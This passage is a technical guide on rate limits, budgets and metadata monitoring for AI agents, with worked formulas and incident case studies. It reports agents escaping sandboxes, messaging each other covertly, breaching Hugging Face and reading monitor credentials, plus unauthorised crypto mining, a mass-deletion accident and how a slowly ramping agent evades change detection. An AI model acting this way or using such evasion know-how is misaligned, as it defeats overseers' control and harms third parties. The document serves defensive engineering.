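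Anthropic wrote that it expected the caps to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising the company's systems in other ways. This implies that the caps weren't that low in May 2025. Anthropic also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw the caps as a step towards that.

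The security standard these controls support covers criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. A byte cap might still slow these attackers, but Anthropic didn't claim that its security as a whole would stop them.

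In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the caps first among ten notable security controls. It said they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", which is less than it had hoped for the year before. The standard still excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Anthropic published no figure for the cap in either document, so outsiders can't calculate how much the cap would slow a theft.

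In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototypes, mainly to test how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had also built a prototype that checks whether replies to real requests come from a particular set of weights, which could help reduce the share of traffic a thief can use.

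Anthropic doesn't mention the bandwidth caps in these updates, so it isn't clear whether the company has reached the low limits it expected. Even an isolated system has to send out replies if it serves customers, and that channel would presumably still need a cap.

### Small secrets

A cap that holds up a large model's weights for years does almost nothing to protect a password. Under a cap of 1 GB a day, a thief with the whole connection would need these times:

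| What the thief wants | Size | Time to send it |
|---|---|---|
| A password | 20 bytes | 2 milliseconds |
| The shop's list of a thousand home addresses | 60 KB | 5 seconds |
| A private model add-on | 100 MB | 2.4 hours |
| A large model's weights | 1 TB | 1,000 days |

Lowering the cap can't fix this. For the address list to take 100 days to leave, the shop would have to cap outgoing data at 600 bytes a day, which is too little for the support agent to send even one ordinary email. Small amounts of data can also travel inside traffic the operator permits, where a byte count can't distinguish them from legitimate content.

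An attacker who steals an API key, the short code that gives a program access to a model, may also have no need to steal the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Nobody took any weights, and no usable limit on outgoing bytes would have stopped someone from copying the key.

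Limiting what the agent can read protects small secrets more effectively than limiting how much it can send. The gateway already holds the shop's passwords, and the shop can also let the support agent look up only the customer whose complaint it is handling. An agent misled by hostile text could still leak that customer's address, but it wouldn't have the other 999.

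## Setting the numbers, and what happens when a limit is reached

So far the shop's limits have been round numbers, such as 20 emails an hour and 50 cents per complaint. An operator can set better ones by measuring how much the agent uses when it works properly and deciding how much loss to tolerate when it doesn't. Measured use sets the minimum, because a lower limit would often interrupt the agent's normal work, and the tolerable loss sets the maximum.

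### A limit from measured use

The shop first decides how often it will tolerate refusing legitimate work. Suppose it tolerates this for one complaint in a hundred and has recorded the cost of each of its last 500 complaints. It multiplies 501 (one more than the number of records) by 0.99, rounds up to 496, and sets the limit at the 496th cost in ascending order. If the next complaint resembles the recorded ones, the chance that it costs more than the limit is at most 1%.

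If the 496th-lowest cost is 40 cents, adding a 25% margin gives the limit of 50 cents. The margin covers changes that the records can't reflect, such as a new model that writes longer replies. A 1% rate needs at least 99 records and a 5% rate at least 19, because with fewer the calculation would require a cost higher than any on record.

The same method works for hourly limits, but refusals cluster in the busiest hours, such as an afternoon when a fire destroys a courier's deliveries. If 99% of hours stay under the limit, the agent will hit it during about 1.7 hours a week.

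A limit based on final costs can also be too low, because the budget must cover reservations. A report that takes two 18-cent calls costs 36 cents, but it needs a budget of 57 cents to cover the first call's 18 cents and the second call's 39-cent reservation. In their Bounded Autonomy defence, Chen and colleagues therefore record the highest total of spending plus the next reservation. They also don't treat an interrupted run as a complete measurement, because a run that an old limit stopped at 50 cents might have needed 80.

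To set a budget, Chen and colleagues take the 95th percentile of their training tasks, raise it according to how far held-out tasks exceeded it, and add 2%. They warn that this carries no formal guarantee. The rule needs at least 19 training tasks, but one of their five groups had only three, and they don't explain how they set that group's budget.

### A limit from tolerable loss

Suppose an agent goes wrong while its token bucket is full, and someone stops it after a time T. The bucket admits at most b + rT actions in that time, where b is its capacity and r its refill rate. If each action does at most c of damage, then:

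loss before a person intervenes ≤ (b + rT) × c

The damage can be in dollars, deleted rows or anything else the operator can count.

The formula applies to a case described in Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. An accounting agent got into a loop and made over 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour, which ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

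Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the trouble began with a corrupted empty value in the ledger, not an attack. A formatting tool failed on the value, and the agent kept trying to correct the record.

The calls cost about $3.33 each, and the agent made more than four a second. The table shows what a bucket with b = 50 and r = 60 an hour would have done if nobody had noticed for 12 hours, and what a $500 budget would have added:

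| Limits | Agent stops after | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as it happened | Under an hour | Over 15,000 | About $50,000 |
| None, unnoticed for 12 hours | 12 hours | 180,000 | $600,000 |
| Rate limit only | 12 hours | 50 + 60 × 12 = 770 | $2,567 |
| $500 budget only | 36 seconds | 150 | $500 |
| Both | 1 hour 40 minutes | 150 | $500 |

The budget limits the bill more than the rate limit does, but without the rate limit, the agent could still send 150 requests to live billing systems in 36 seconds. With both limits in place, someone who responded after ten minutes would stop the agent at 60 calls and $200.

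These figures use the average cost of a call, but the formula needs the maximum. If the most expensive call cost $10, the rate limit alone would guarantee only that the loss stayed below $7,700. Calls also cost more as a task goes on and the history grows. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* includes an OWASP example in which a turn costs about a tenth of a cent at the start and 50 cents by turn 100. The operator can avoid guessing c by making each permit in the bucket represent a dollar amount.

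### How long it takes to notice

T includes the time until a warning appears, the time until someone reads it and the time that person needs to stop the agent. Bills make poor warnings because they arrive late. Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* cites practitioners who say cloud billing lags about a day behind what agents can spend, and describes one agent that set up $6,531 of oversized infrastructure in 24 hours. If the accounting agent's operator relied on a bill that arrived after a day, the same rate limit would allow 1,490 calls, or $4,967.

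A budget that only sends an alert doesn't shorten T unless someone is awake to act on it. The operator should also check that a hard limit really stops requests. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker used a forgotten API key belonging to Jesse Davies, an AI consultant, to send over 60,000 requests overnight. Neither the budget nor a $1,400 spending cap stopped the spending.

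The shop can measure T with a drill. It starts a harmless looping agent at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without telling the person on call, and times how long the agent runs.

Some accidents are over before anyone can respond. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes one at Anthropic, where Malhotra works. A cleanup agent was supposed to delete unneeded workloads (jobs running on shared machines). One step of its selection came out empty, so the selection matched every workload. The agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. Some of the deleted workloads were long training jobs that may not have saved their progress.

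In 90 seconds, a refill rate of 60 permits an hour adds only one or two permits, so the loss depends almost entirely on the burst allowance, b. With b = 10, the agent could have deleted 11 workloads. An operator worried about fast, destructive mistakes should therefore keep the burst allowance small, even if the hourly rate has to be high.

Malhotra sets limits based on whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and how bad a mistake would be, which he calls the undo test. If the agent can undo the action and the damage would be acceptable, the system logs the action and lets it proceed. Otherwise someone else has to approve it. The shop could let the agent tag orders freely but set its limit for deleting them to zero.

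### When the two numbers conflict

If an agent's legitimate work needs less than the tolerable loss allows, any limit between those two amounts will work. A limit near the lower end is usually better, since legitimate work will rarely need the extra room and a fault will use it.

The call rate an agent needs can conflict with the loss its owner can tolerate. The shop's report writer needs 100 calls in a busy hour, with bursts of 30, and each call can cost up to 39 cents. Suppose the shop can tolerate a $50 loss, which pays for 128 calls at that price. A limit that allows the needed rate would let the agent make those calls in (128 − 30)/100 hours, or about 59 minutes. Someone would have to notice and stop it within that time, which is realistic on a Monday morning but not on a Saturday night.

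No hourly limit can satisfy both requirements over a weekend, so the shop has to change something else. It could use a lower limit outside working hours, or a $50 budget that only a person can renew. It could also cap replies at 4,000 tokens, which lowers the maximum cost to 21 cents and gives staff about two hours to respond. If none of these is acceptable, the shop has to tolerate either more false refusals or a larger loss.

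### Responses at the limit

Refusing the request is only one possible response. The others differ in how much honest work they preserve and how much a faulty agent can still do:

| Response | Where it fits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a person | Unusual but affordable use | The agent continues at full speed until someone acts |
| Slow the agent | Brief excesses | A loop continues, and long delays cause timeouts |
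| Queue the request | Work that can wait | The queue fills, or requests go out after they have stopped being useful |
| Switch to a cheaper model | Spending limits | The answers may get worse, and a loop can run for longer |
| Pause and keep the agent's state | Long tasks that someone can review | The paused agent holds memory, and its information goes out of date |
| Kill the agent | Active harm, or an agent the operator no longer trusts | Unsaved work is gone, and actions may be half finished |
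| Ask a person before continuing | Actions that are hard to undo | Work stops until someone answers, and people who get too many requests may approve without reading |

An operator can apply several of these in sequence, as Microsoft does in TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of a whole agent run. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer with what it already has. If the next call's maximum cost wouldn't fit in the remaining budget, TokenOps shortens the allowed reply or halts the run. When the run reaches its budget, TokenOps halts it and refuses further calls until an operator resumes it. Microsoft treats halting as a last resort because stopping a legitimate run causes an outage.

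In 27 trials, Microsoft's controls reduced the average cost per run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents. The number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Microsoft compared the controls only with no controls, so the trials don't show whether steering the agent works better than stopping it. The cost figures also don't show whether the agent's answers were right.

Switching a stuck agent to a cheaper model has a drawback, because the agent can make many more calls before its budget runs out. Suppose the report writer's loop has spent $40 of its $50 budget, after 222 calls, and the gateway switches it to a model at a tenth of the price. The remaining $10 then pays for about 555 more calls, compared with 55 at the old price. The bill is still at most $50, but any database or tool that the loop calls each time gets more than twice as many requests in total. The gateway should therefore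 also limit the number of calls when it switches models.

Warnings work better if they cover the agent's combined activity. Malhotra's team tracked how many investigations into failed test jobs an agent opened each hour. One morning the number rose far above normal and triggered an alert. Each investigation looked reasonable, but dozens of failures had the same cause. The team rightly told the agent to look for a shared cause first rather than stopping it, and it then opened fewer redundant investigations.

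When an agent has done hours of work, pausing it is usually better than killing it, since killing it can lose its history and unsaved files. A pause also lets a person inspect the run before deciding whether to resume it. Pausing the sandbox doesn't stop work already under way elsewhere, so the operator also has to cancel queued emails and database jobs.

Only a person should be able to approve an exception. After the deletions at Anthropic, a neighbouring team capped the number of deletions per hour for each kind of resource and each area of the system. Engineers can bypass the cap, but the bypass doesn't work inside an agent's session. An agent that reaches the cap can only ask a person to run the command.

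### Refusals and retry storms

A program often tries again when its request is refused. If many programs do this at once, they can keep a service overloaded after the original problem has ended. Engineers call this a retry storm.

Suppose a database can answer 100 queries a second and normally gets 90. It fails for a minute, leaving 5,400 queries unanswered. If the clients resend them all every second while new queries keep arriving, the database receives nearly 5,500 queries in its first second back. It has spare capacity for only 10 of the old queries a second, so clearing them takes nine minutes even if rejecting the rest uses none of its capacity. If rejecting a query takes significant work, the database may not recover at all.

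The standard remedy is for each client to wait longer after every failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, and to add a random delay so that clients don't all retry together. The random delay matters even when the refusal specifies how long to wait. If the gateway refuses 50 agents at once with a 60-second wait, and none of them adds a random delay, it will get all 50 requests again at the same moment.

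A good refusal includes the limit, how much of it the agent has used, and the earliest time a retry could succeed. For the support agent, that might be "20 of 20 emails used, next one in 3 minutes". The program around the agent can then wait without calling the model. If a budget is exhausted, waiting won't help, so the refusal should make clear that retries will fail until a person raises the budget. Otherwise, the program may keep retrying for hours.

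The shop can't rely on every client to follow these instructions. The gateway therefore has to check the count before it does any heavy processing, so that refusing a request takes little computation. It should also cap the number of refused attempts from each agent and disconnect any agent that ignores the waiting time. Otherwise, an agent stuck in a loop could overload the gateway and delay every other agent.

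### When the limiter itself fails

If the gateway can't reach its counter, it has to either refuse requests (fail closed) or admit them (fail open). The right choice depends on whether blocking legitimate requests or admitting requests over the limit would do more harm.

At the accounting agent's speed, ten minutes without a limit would cost about $8,300. An hour of refusals would delay about eight complaints if the shop gets 200 spread evenly over the day. The shop should fail closed for model spending, refunds and emails. It might fail open for order lookups, which cost little and change nothing, if the database has its own concurrency limit.

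If the limiter fails open, anyone who can overload the counter, including the agent, can remove the limit. If it fails closed, they can stop every agent instead. The operator can make the counter harder to overload by keeping it on a network that agents can't reach and by limiting how often each agent can trigger a lookup.

Between the two extremes, each copy of the gateway could have a small emergency allowance. With five copies, ten calls per copy and a maximum of 39 cents per call, the extra loss would be at most $19.50. Each copy has to record on disk how much of its allowance it has used, because otherwise it would get a new allowance every time it restarted.

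Microsoft's TokenOps offers a similar choice in normal operation. By default, it checks a local copy of the count and updates the shared one after each call, which is fast but can let usage exceed the limit. A strict check, which fails closed, reads the shared count before every call, which adds a trip over the network.

A configuration mistake can also make a limiter fail open, even without an outage. If someone misspells the name of a budget, the software might find no such budget and run the agent without one. Docker reports an undefined budget name as an error when it reads the configuration.

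### Using up a budget to stop honest work

An attacker can also exhaust a hard limit on purpose. Someone with 25 accounts could use up the shop's daily $50 with false complaints, and the lower the budget, the less work this takes.

SC Media reports that the security company Forcepoint simulated an attack on a research agent, in which a poisoned source kept returning related topics to investigate. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10 before the demonstration's own cap stopped it. Another agent had a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow topics, and a circuit breaker that stopped the run when tasks multiplied too fast. It made one call, at a cost of 2 cents.

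The limits saved $9.98, but the attacker ended the agent's research with a single hostile page. Forcepoint hasn't seen this attack outside its simulation.

Separate budgets can stop an attacker in one group from using up another group's money. The shop could reserve $30 of its daily $50 for customers with a paid order, so that complaints from new accounts could use at most $20. Separate budgets don't protect a task that has read hostile text, because the attacker can still exhaust that task's budget. Restarting the task with a new budget would give the attacker another one to waste. Chen and colleagues address this with a recovery budget that nothing can refill.

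### Bounded Autonomy

Chen and colleagues' system divides each task into fixed subtasks. Each subtask gets a single token budget, and retrying or renaming the subtask doesn't renew it. The system confirms that a subtask is complete by checking the business's own records, such as an order's status. It then replaces the subtask's history with a short summary built by fixed rules, so padding doesn't carry over into the next subtask's prompts.

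The system reserves 10% of a task's total tokens for recovery, in a pool that all its subtasks share. A task gets at most three recovery attempts. It can also make at most 100 model calls and 400 tool calls, and run for at most 35 minutes.

When a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the gateway freezes it. The system checks which actions took effect, builds a new prompt from verified facts, and resumes from there using the pool. It keeps successful actions and doesn't repeat any whose outcome is unknown.

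The researchers tested this defense on 127 simulated tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. The comparison agent had the same subtasks and step limit, but no token budgets or recovery. Without an attack, the two agents did about equally well. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens on average. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defended agent completed 86% of tasks, compared with 83% for the other agent, and used 1.4% fewer tokens.

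Under attack, the savings varied widely. These are the results with Qwen at the strongest level of each attack:

| Attack | Average tokens without the defence | Average tokens with it | Tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding that stays in the prompt | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| One huge tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 percentage points lower with it |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

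The defence saved 77% of the tokens when a tool returned 512 kilobytes of repeated text, and about 74% with DeepSeek. It saved far less against false errors, probably because the attack injected at most four per task and so wasted few tokens. A difference of 3 points is about four tasks, which could easily be chance. The 14-point loss under persistent padding is about 18 tasks, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

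The recovery pool greatly increased task completion. With recovery off, the defended agent completed only 21% of tasks under the padding attack, 23% with huge tool results and 31% with false errors, averaged over all attack strengths. With recovery on, it completed 58%, 64% and 55%. The attacks used between 19% and 39% of the pool on average. Budgets alone would have limited spending but let the attacker stop most of the work.

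The experiment doesn't show how much of the token saving came from the budgets and how much from dropping old history or limiting the size of tool results. Operators would also have to define the subtasks and write a check for each one. That's practical for refunds or rebookings, where a database can confirm the result, but much harder for open-ended research. The system also inspects tool arguments and results to detect loops, so it isn't payload-blind.

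### Testing the limits

The shop should try to break its limits before relying on them. It can replace the model provider and the mail server with test versions that count what arrives and charge nothing. These counts matter because the gateway's own figures may be wrong. Microsoft found this in TokenOps when two agents in separate processes each kept their own count of a shared $2 budget. Every local check passed, but together the agents could spend $4.

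For these tests, suppose the gateway has two copies that share a bucket with b = 50 and r = 60 an hour:

| Test | Procedure | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A client that ignores refusals | Send 100 requests a second for 10 minutes and never wait | The test provider receives at most 60. Each refusal gives a waiting time, and other agents' requests still go through |
| A burst of parallel calls | Set a $100 budget and send 50 calls at once, each of which could cost $10 | At most 10 start together, and total spending never exceeds $100 |
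| Loss of a gateway copy | Repeat the first test and shut down one copy after 5 minutes | The provider still receives at most 60. The lost copy's reservations remain in place, and no call goes out twice |
| Loss of the counter | Disconnect the shared store, then bring it back with its data missing | The gateway refuses emails and refunds, and admits other requests only within the emergency allowance. Earlier use still counts after the store returns |
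| A search for unmetered paths | From inside the sandbox, try every route to the outside | Each attempt either fails or appears in the gateway's count |

A wrong result often points to the cause. If the provider receives about 115 requests in the third test, each copy is probably keeping its own count. In the fourth test, it is easy to miss that the store has come back without its data, because the counters seem to work normally even though restarting at zero has given every agent a new budget. The gateway should refuse requests from tasks with missing records until it has rebuilt their totals from a separate log.

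For the last test, the shop should try direct connections to the model provider, a second mail service, name lookups, the package repository, the staff chat's link previews and any old passwords left in the sandbox. It should repeat the attempts from a script and from a sub-agent, since a rule may cover only the agent's main process. This test can miss a route nobody thinks to try, so the shop should also compare the gateway's daily totals with the provider's bill. If the bill includes calls the gateway never recorded, either some route bypasses the gateway or someone else has the key.

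## What counts, sizes and timings can reveal

The shop's gateway has to record the metadata of every request to enforce its limits, and it can use the same records to flag unusual activity. An agent that usually makes 40 order lookups an hour and suddenly makes 400 is still within its limit of 500, but someone should probably check what it is doing.

The shop can notice several kinds of change without reading any messages:

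| Change | Example for the support agent | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden volume | 400 order lookups in an hour instead of 40 | A courier's van burned down |
| New destination | A first connection to a file-sharing site | A supplier moved its price list |
| Odd hours | Thirty refunds at 3 a.m. | Work that queued up during an outage |
| Unusual ratio of data sent to data received | 5 MB sent to the courier and 2 KB received | Photos of a damaged parcel |
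| Repeated refusals | 200 blocked emails in ten minutes | A program that retries too quickly |

Since each change can have a harmless cause, the shop should usually respond to an alarm by pausing the agent. New destinations are the easiest to check, because the support agent needs only a few and the shop can list them. To judge volumes and ratios, the shop needs to know what is normal for that agent at that time of day.

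### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes that it intended to isolate from the internet, with a shared internal service supplying software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence of alerts and responses:

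| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages in the package service and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
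| July 4–5 | Sustained high-volume activity by agents made the package service unavailable, and an alert followed | Staff found signs of a break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI lists no alert of its own for these days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
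| July 19 | A monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related calls | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, and linked the two incidents on July 20 |

A port sweep is a rapid series of connection attempts to find out which services on a network respond. An operator can detect one from destinations and times alone, so the June 27 alert is an example of a useful warning from metadata, two weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI doesn't explain why staff let the run continue. They may have expected a hacking test to produce suspicious traffic and taken the alert for a false alarm.

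Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. An automatic pause at 12:03 might have prevented this, as long as the agents couldn't switch it off.

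### What a volume limit would have changed

A limit on how many different addresses and ports an agent could try per minute would have slowed the port sweep. Trying 100 ports on each of 254 machines takes 25,400 attempts, or about seven hours at 60 a minute. OpenAI doesn't say how large the real sweep was.

A limit on requests to the package service would probably have prevented the outage of July 4. But staff discovered the break-in while recovering from that outage. If a limiter had quietly delayed the excess requests, the break-in might have gone unnoticed for longer. The operator should therefore treat a large number of delayed or refused requests as an alarm.

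Limits on how long each agent could work might have helped more. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had more tokens for reasoning. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A tighter budget would have ended many attempts at these tasks sooner, but OpenAI had set generous budgets to measure the most its models could do.

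A cap on bytes would have done much less. OpenAI gives sizes for two transfers, 16 MB and 731 MB, and both would fit within a cap of 1 GB a day. A cap of 100 MB a day would have stretched the larger transfer over more than a week, but only if it covered incoming data, because the agents were downloading that file into OpenAI's environment. A cap that low could also block legitimate downloads, since some machine-learning packages are hundreds of megabytes. The passwords and access keys the agents collected were far too small for any byte cap to matter.

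Some of the activity took place on Hugging Face's own servers, where OpenAI's meters couldn't measure it. A program that the agents installed there fetched new instructions every five seconds. Twelve requests a minute from each server wouldn't stand out by volume, but people rarely send requests at such regular intervals for hours at a time. Hugging Face could have looked for this pattern in its records of request times.

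OpenAI's planned changes include alerts on unusual traffic volumes and a tool that can halt evaluations by task or type of agent. OpenAI now expects the relevant teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a page about the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm. It is also working on ending evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. That system reads content, and OpenAI assessed it already knowing what to look for.

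### Espionage and cryptocurrency mining

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a group that Anthropic considers sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. At the peak of its activity, the group made thousands of requests, several per second. Claude also took in far more data than it produced, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that it was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people.

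Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, though by then the campaign was under way. It doesn't say which measurements triggered it, and it can read the requests as well as count them. The request rate is good evidence that software was sending the requests, because no person could work that fast. It's weak evidence of espionage, since ordinary coding agents can send requests quickly too. The ratio of input to output tokens is also weak evidence of espionage, since the shop's report writer takes in 25 tokens for every token it writes.

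PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports scepticism about Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign. Request rates aren't enough to settle whether the estimate is right, because a person's few decisions may matter more than thousands of automated steps.

Traffic also gave a sign when an agent at Alibaba mined cryptocurrency without authorisation during training, a case described in *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on the company's ROME model. Mining takes huge numbers of calculations, so the amount of computation should be a stronger sign than the traffic. The coding agents that Zheng and colleagues measured used little processor time, so a miner would stand out on a machine running agents like these. On a training server that is always busy, the operator would have to measure each sandbox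 separately to notice it.

### How long it takes to detect a change

Suppose an agent normally makes 100 calls an hour, and a fault raises this to 110. If calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution and typically varies by the square root of the average, or about 10, so an hour with 110 calls is normal. An alarm that checks each hour separately would need a threshold of about 140 calls to give no more than one false alarm a year. At the new rate, the count would take almost two weeks, on average, to reach that threshold.

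It's faster to add up the evidence over many hours. Let λ₀ be the normal rate and λ₁ the rate the operator wants to detect. After an hour with n calls, the gateway updates a score:

```
score = max(0, score + n * ln(λ₁ / λ₀) - (λ₁ - λ₀))
if score >= ln(γ):
    raise the alarm
```

Each hour, the score changes by the natural logarithm of how much more likely that hour's number of calls is at the new rate than at the old one. If the old rate is 100 calls an hour and the new rate is 110, an hour with 110 calls adds 0.48 and an hour with 100 calls subtracts 0.47. While the agent behaves normally, the score keeps falling back to zero. With an alarm threshold of ln γ, false alarms are on average at least γ hours apart.

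After the change, the score rises by an average of D an hour, where D is the information that each hour gives for telling the two patterns apart. Since the score has to climb to ln γ, the average delay is roughly:

delay ≈ ln γ ÷ D, where D = λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) for Poisson counts

For one false alarm a year, γ is 8,760 hours and ln γ is 9.08. If the rate rises to 110, D is 110 × ln 1.1 − 10 = 0.48, and the delay is about 19 hours. The table compares this with a smaller and a larger change:

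| New rate, calls per hour | D per hour | Average delay | Extra calls before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.12 | 74 hours | 369 |
| 110 | 0.48 | 19 hours | 188 |
| 200 | 38.6 | 14 minutes | 24 |

The same calculation in minutes instead of hours gives a detection delay of 27 hours for the change to 110 and 20 minutes for the change to 200. These delays are approximate because the formula ignores smaller terms. The gateway can detect the change to 200 within minutes only if it updates the score continuously instead of once an hour.

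For small changes, halving the increase in activity makes detection take about four times as long and lets through about twice as many extra calls. An agent that wants to avoid attention therefore gains by increasing its activity only slightly. If its activity follows the normal pattern exactly, D is zero and longer monitoring won't reveal it.

False alarms can be made much rarer with a fairly small increase in detection time. A company with 100 agents and one false alarm per agent per year would get about two a week. To get only one a year in total, it would have to set γ to 100 years for each agent. This raises ln γ from 9.08 to 13.68, so detecting the change to 110 takes 28 hours instead of 19.

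The operator can also combine meters. If two vary independently, their values of D add, so a second meter as informative as the first halves the delay. Rare events are especially informative. Suppose a normal agent contacts an unfamiliar destination once a year, and a faulty or hostile one does so once an hour. The first such contact adds ln 8,760 to the score, which is enough alone to raise the alarm.

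A real agent's average request rate varies. The support agent is busier after a delivery failure, and each complaint sets off a cluster of calls. The Poisson formula would give far too many false alarms here, so the shop would have to use separate normal rates for busy and quiet hours and estimate the variation from its own records. More variation means a smaller D and a longer delay. The shop should also avoid updating the normal rate automatically from recent traffic alone, because an agent that slowly increased its activity would raise that rate too.

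### Recognising agents by their traffic

In *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class*, Nair and Kurup (2026) tested whether a router can recognise agent traffic without decrypting it. In their design, the router gives priority to connections marked as agent traffic, so other senders have a reason to fake the mark. A classifier checks each marked connection and moves suspected fakes to a slower queue.

The classifier uses five features: how long the connection lasts, its speed, the ratio of data sent to data received, how evenly the packets arrive, and the length of the agent's chain of tool calls. The router can measure the first four itself, but the fifth has to come from a trusted gateway.

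Nair and Kurup first tested this in a simulation where just over half the fakes imitated the duration, speed and even timing of agent traffic. The results show how much the classifier depended on the gateway's record:

| Traffic observed | Fakes accepted with all five features | Fakes accepted without the gateway's record |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 packets | 38% | 54% |
| First 10 packets | 33% | 51% |
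| Whole connection | 30% | 46% |

With all five features, the classifier wrongly rejected about 4% of genuine agent connections. The gateway's record helped partly because of how Nair and Kurup built the simulation, which gave 92% of the fakes a chain length of one.

In a second test, the researchers sent traffic through a real Linux network stack and used only the four features that a router can measure. Over five runs, the classifier caught all 100 fakes that behaved like large file transfers, typically within 36 milliseconds. These fakes were easy to recognise because they moved about 30 times as much data per session as genuine agents. The researchers then added 30 fakes that copied the agents' message pattern, and the classifier caught none of them. Its training data hadn't included such fakes as negative examples, but a version trained with them would still have caught only a third.

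Network delay caused a different problem. On a link with almost no delay, an agent's packets arrived more evenly than a person's 88% to 89% of the time. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, this fell to between 22% and 27%, so more evenly spaced packets now suggested a person rather than an agent. A classifier trained without delay then accepted every human connection and every file transfer as agent traffic. Retraining on delayed traffic only partly fixed this. An operator who moves agents to a distant data centre may therefore have to measure their normal timing again.

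Nair and Kurup trained and tested the classifier only on synthetic traffic from one generator, so the results probably overstate how well it would work on real traffic. They treat the rate cap on the priority queue as the main safeguard, because it limits the harm from fakes that the classifier misses.

They also point out that records can arrive late. With the default settings on some Cisco routers, the record of a short connection may arrive only after 15 seconds of inactivity, and the record of a long one may take up to 30 minutes. An operator who relies on these records can't detect a change within 14 minutes if the activity takes place inside one long connection.

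### Behavioural twins

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) looked for agents that employees run on Windows computers without their employer's approval. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify these agents, because ordinary software can do the same things. For example, a script might call a language model every five seconds and run a command after each reply. If it called a public list of software packages instead of the model, it would be a harmless automation script with the same pattern of activity. They call this second script the agent's behavioural twin.

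They tested two rules based on behaviour. One flagged any program in a common scripting language or similar runtime that held an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell. The other did the same for any kind of program. The test included 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, 3 of them twins:

| Method | Agents detected | Harmless workloads flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scripting programs only | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
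| Any program | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Agent Detector, which also identifies the remote service | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

Both rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Agent Detector, the researchers' own program, avoided these mistakes mainly by checking whether a program was connected to a known model provider. Its perfect score overstates its accuracy, because the researchers had corrected it after seeing it fail on some of these cases. In a separate test of known weaknesses, it missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

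The two rules used only the structure of programs and connections. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that timing and volume might separate real agents from real automation, but leave testing this to future work. Their results show that recording destinations is useful, and a limiter can do that without reading payloads.

The shop has an easier task than these researchers because its gateway already links each request to an agent. The shop can compare the support agent's requests directly with that agent's past activity.

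## What payload-blind limits cannot detect

Comparing the support agent with its own past helps only if its harmful requests differ from its normal ones in number, time, size or destination. If they don't, no payload-blind limit can separate them, however much history the shop collects.

### Why identical metadata gets identical treatment

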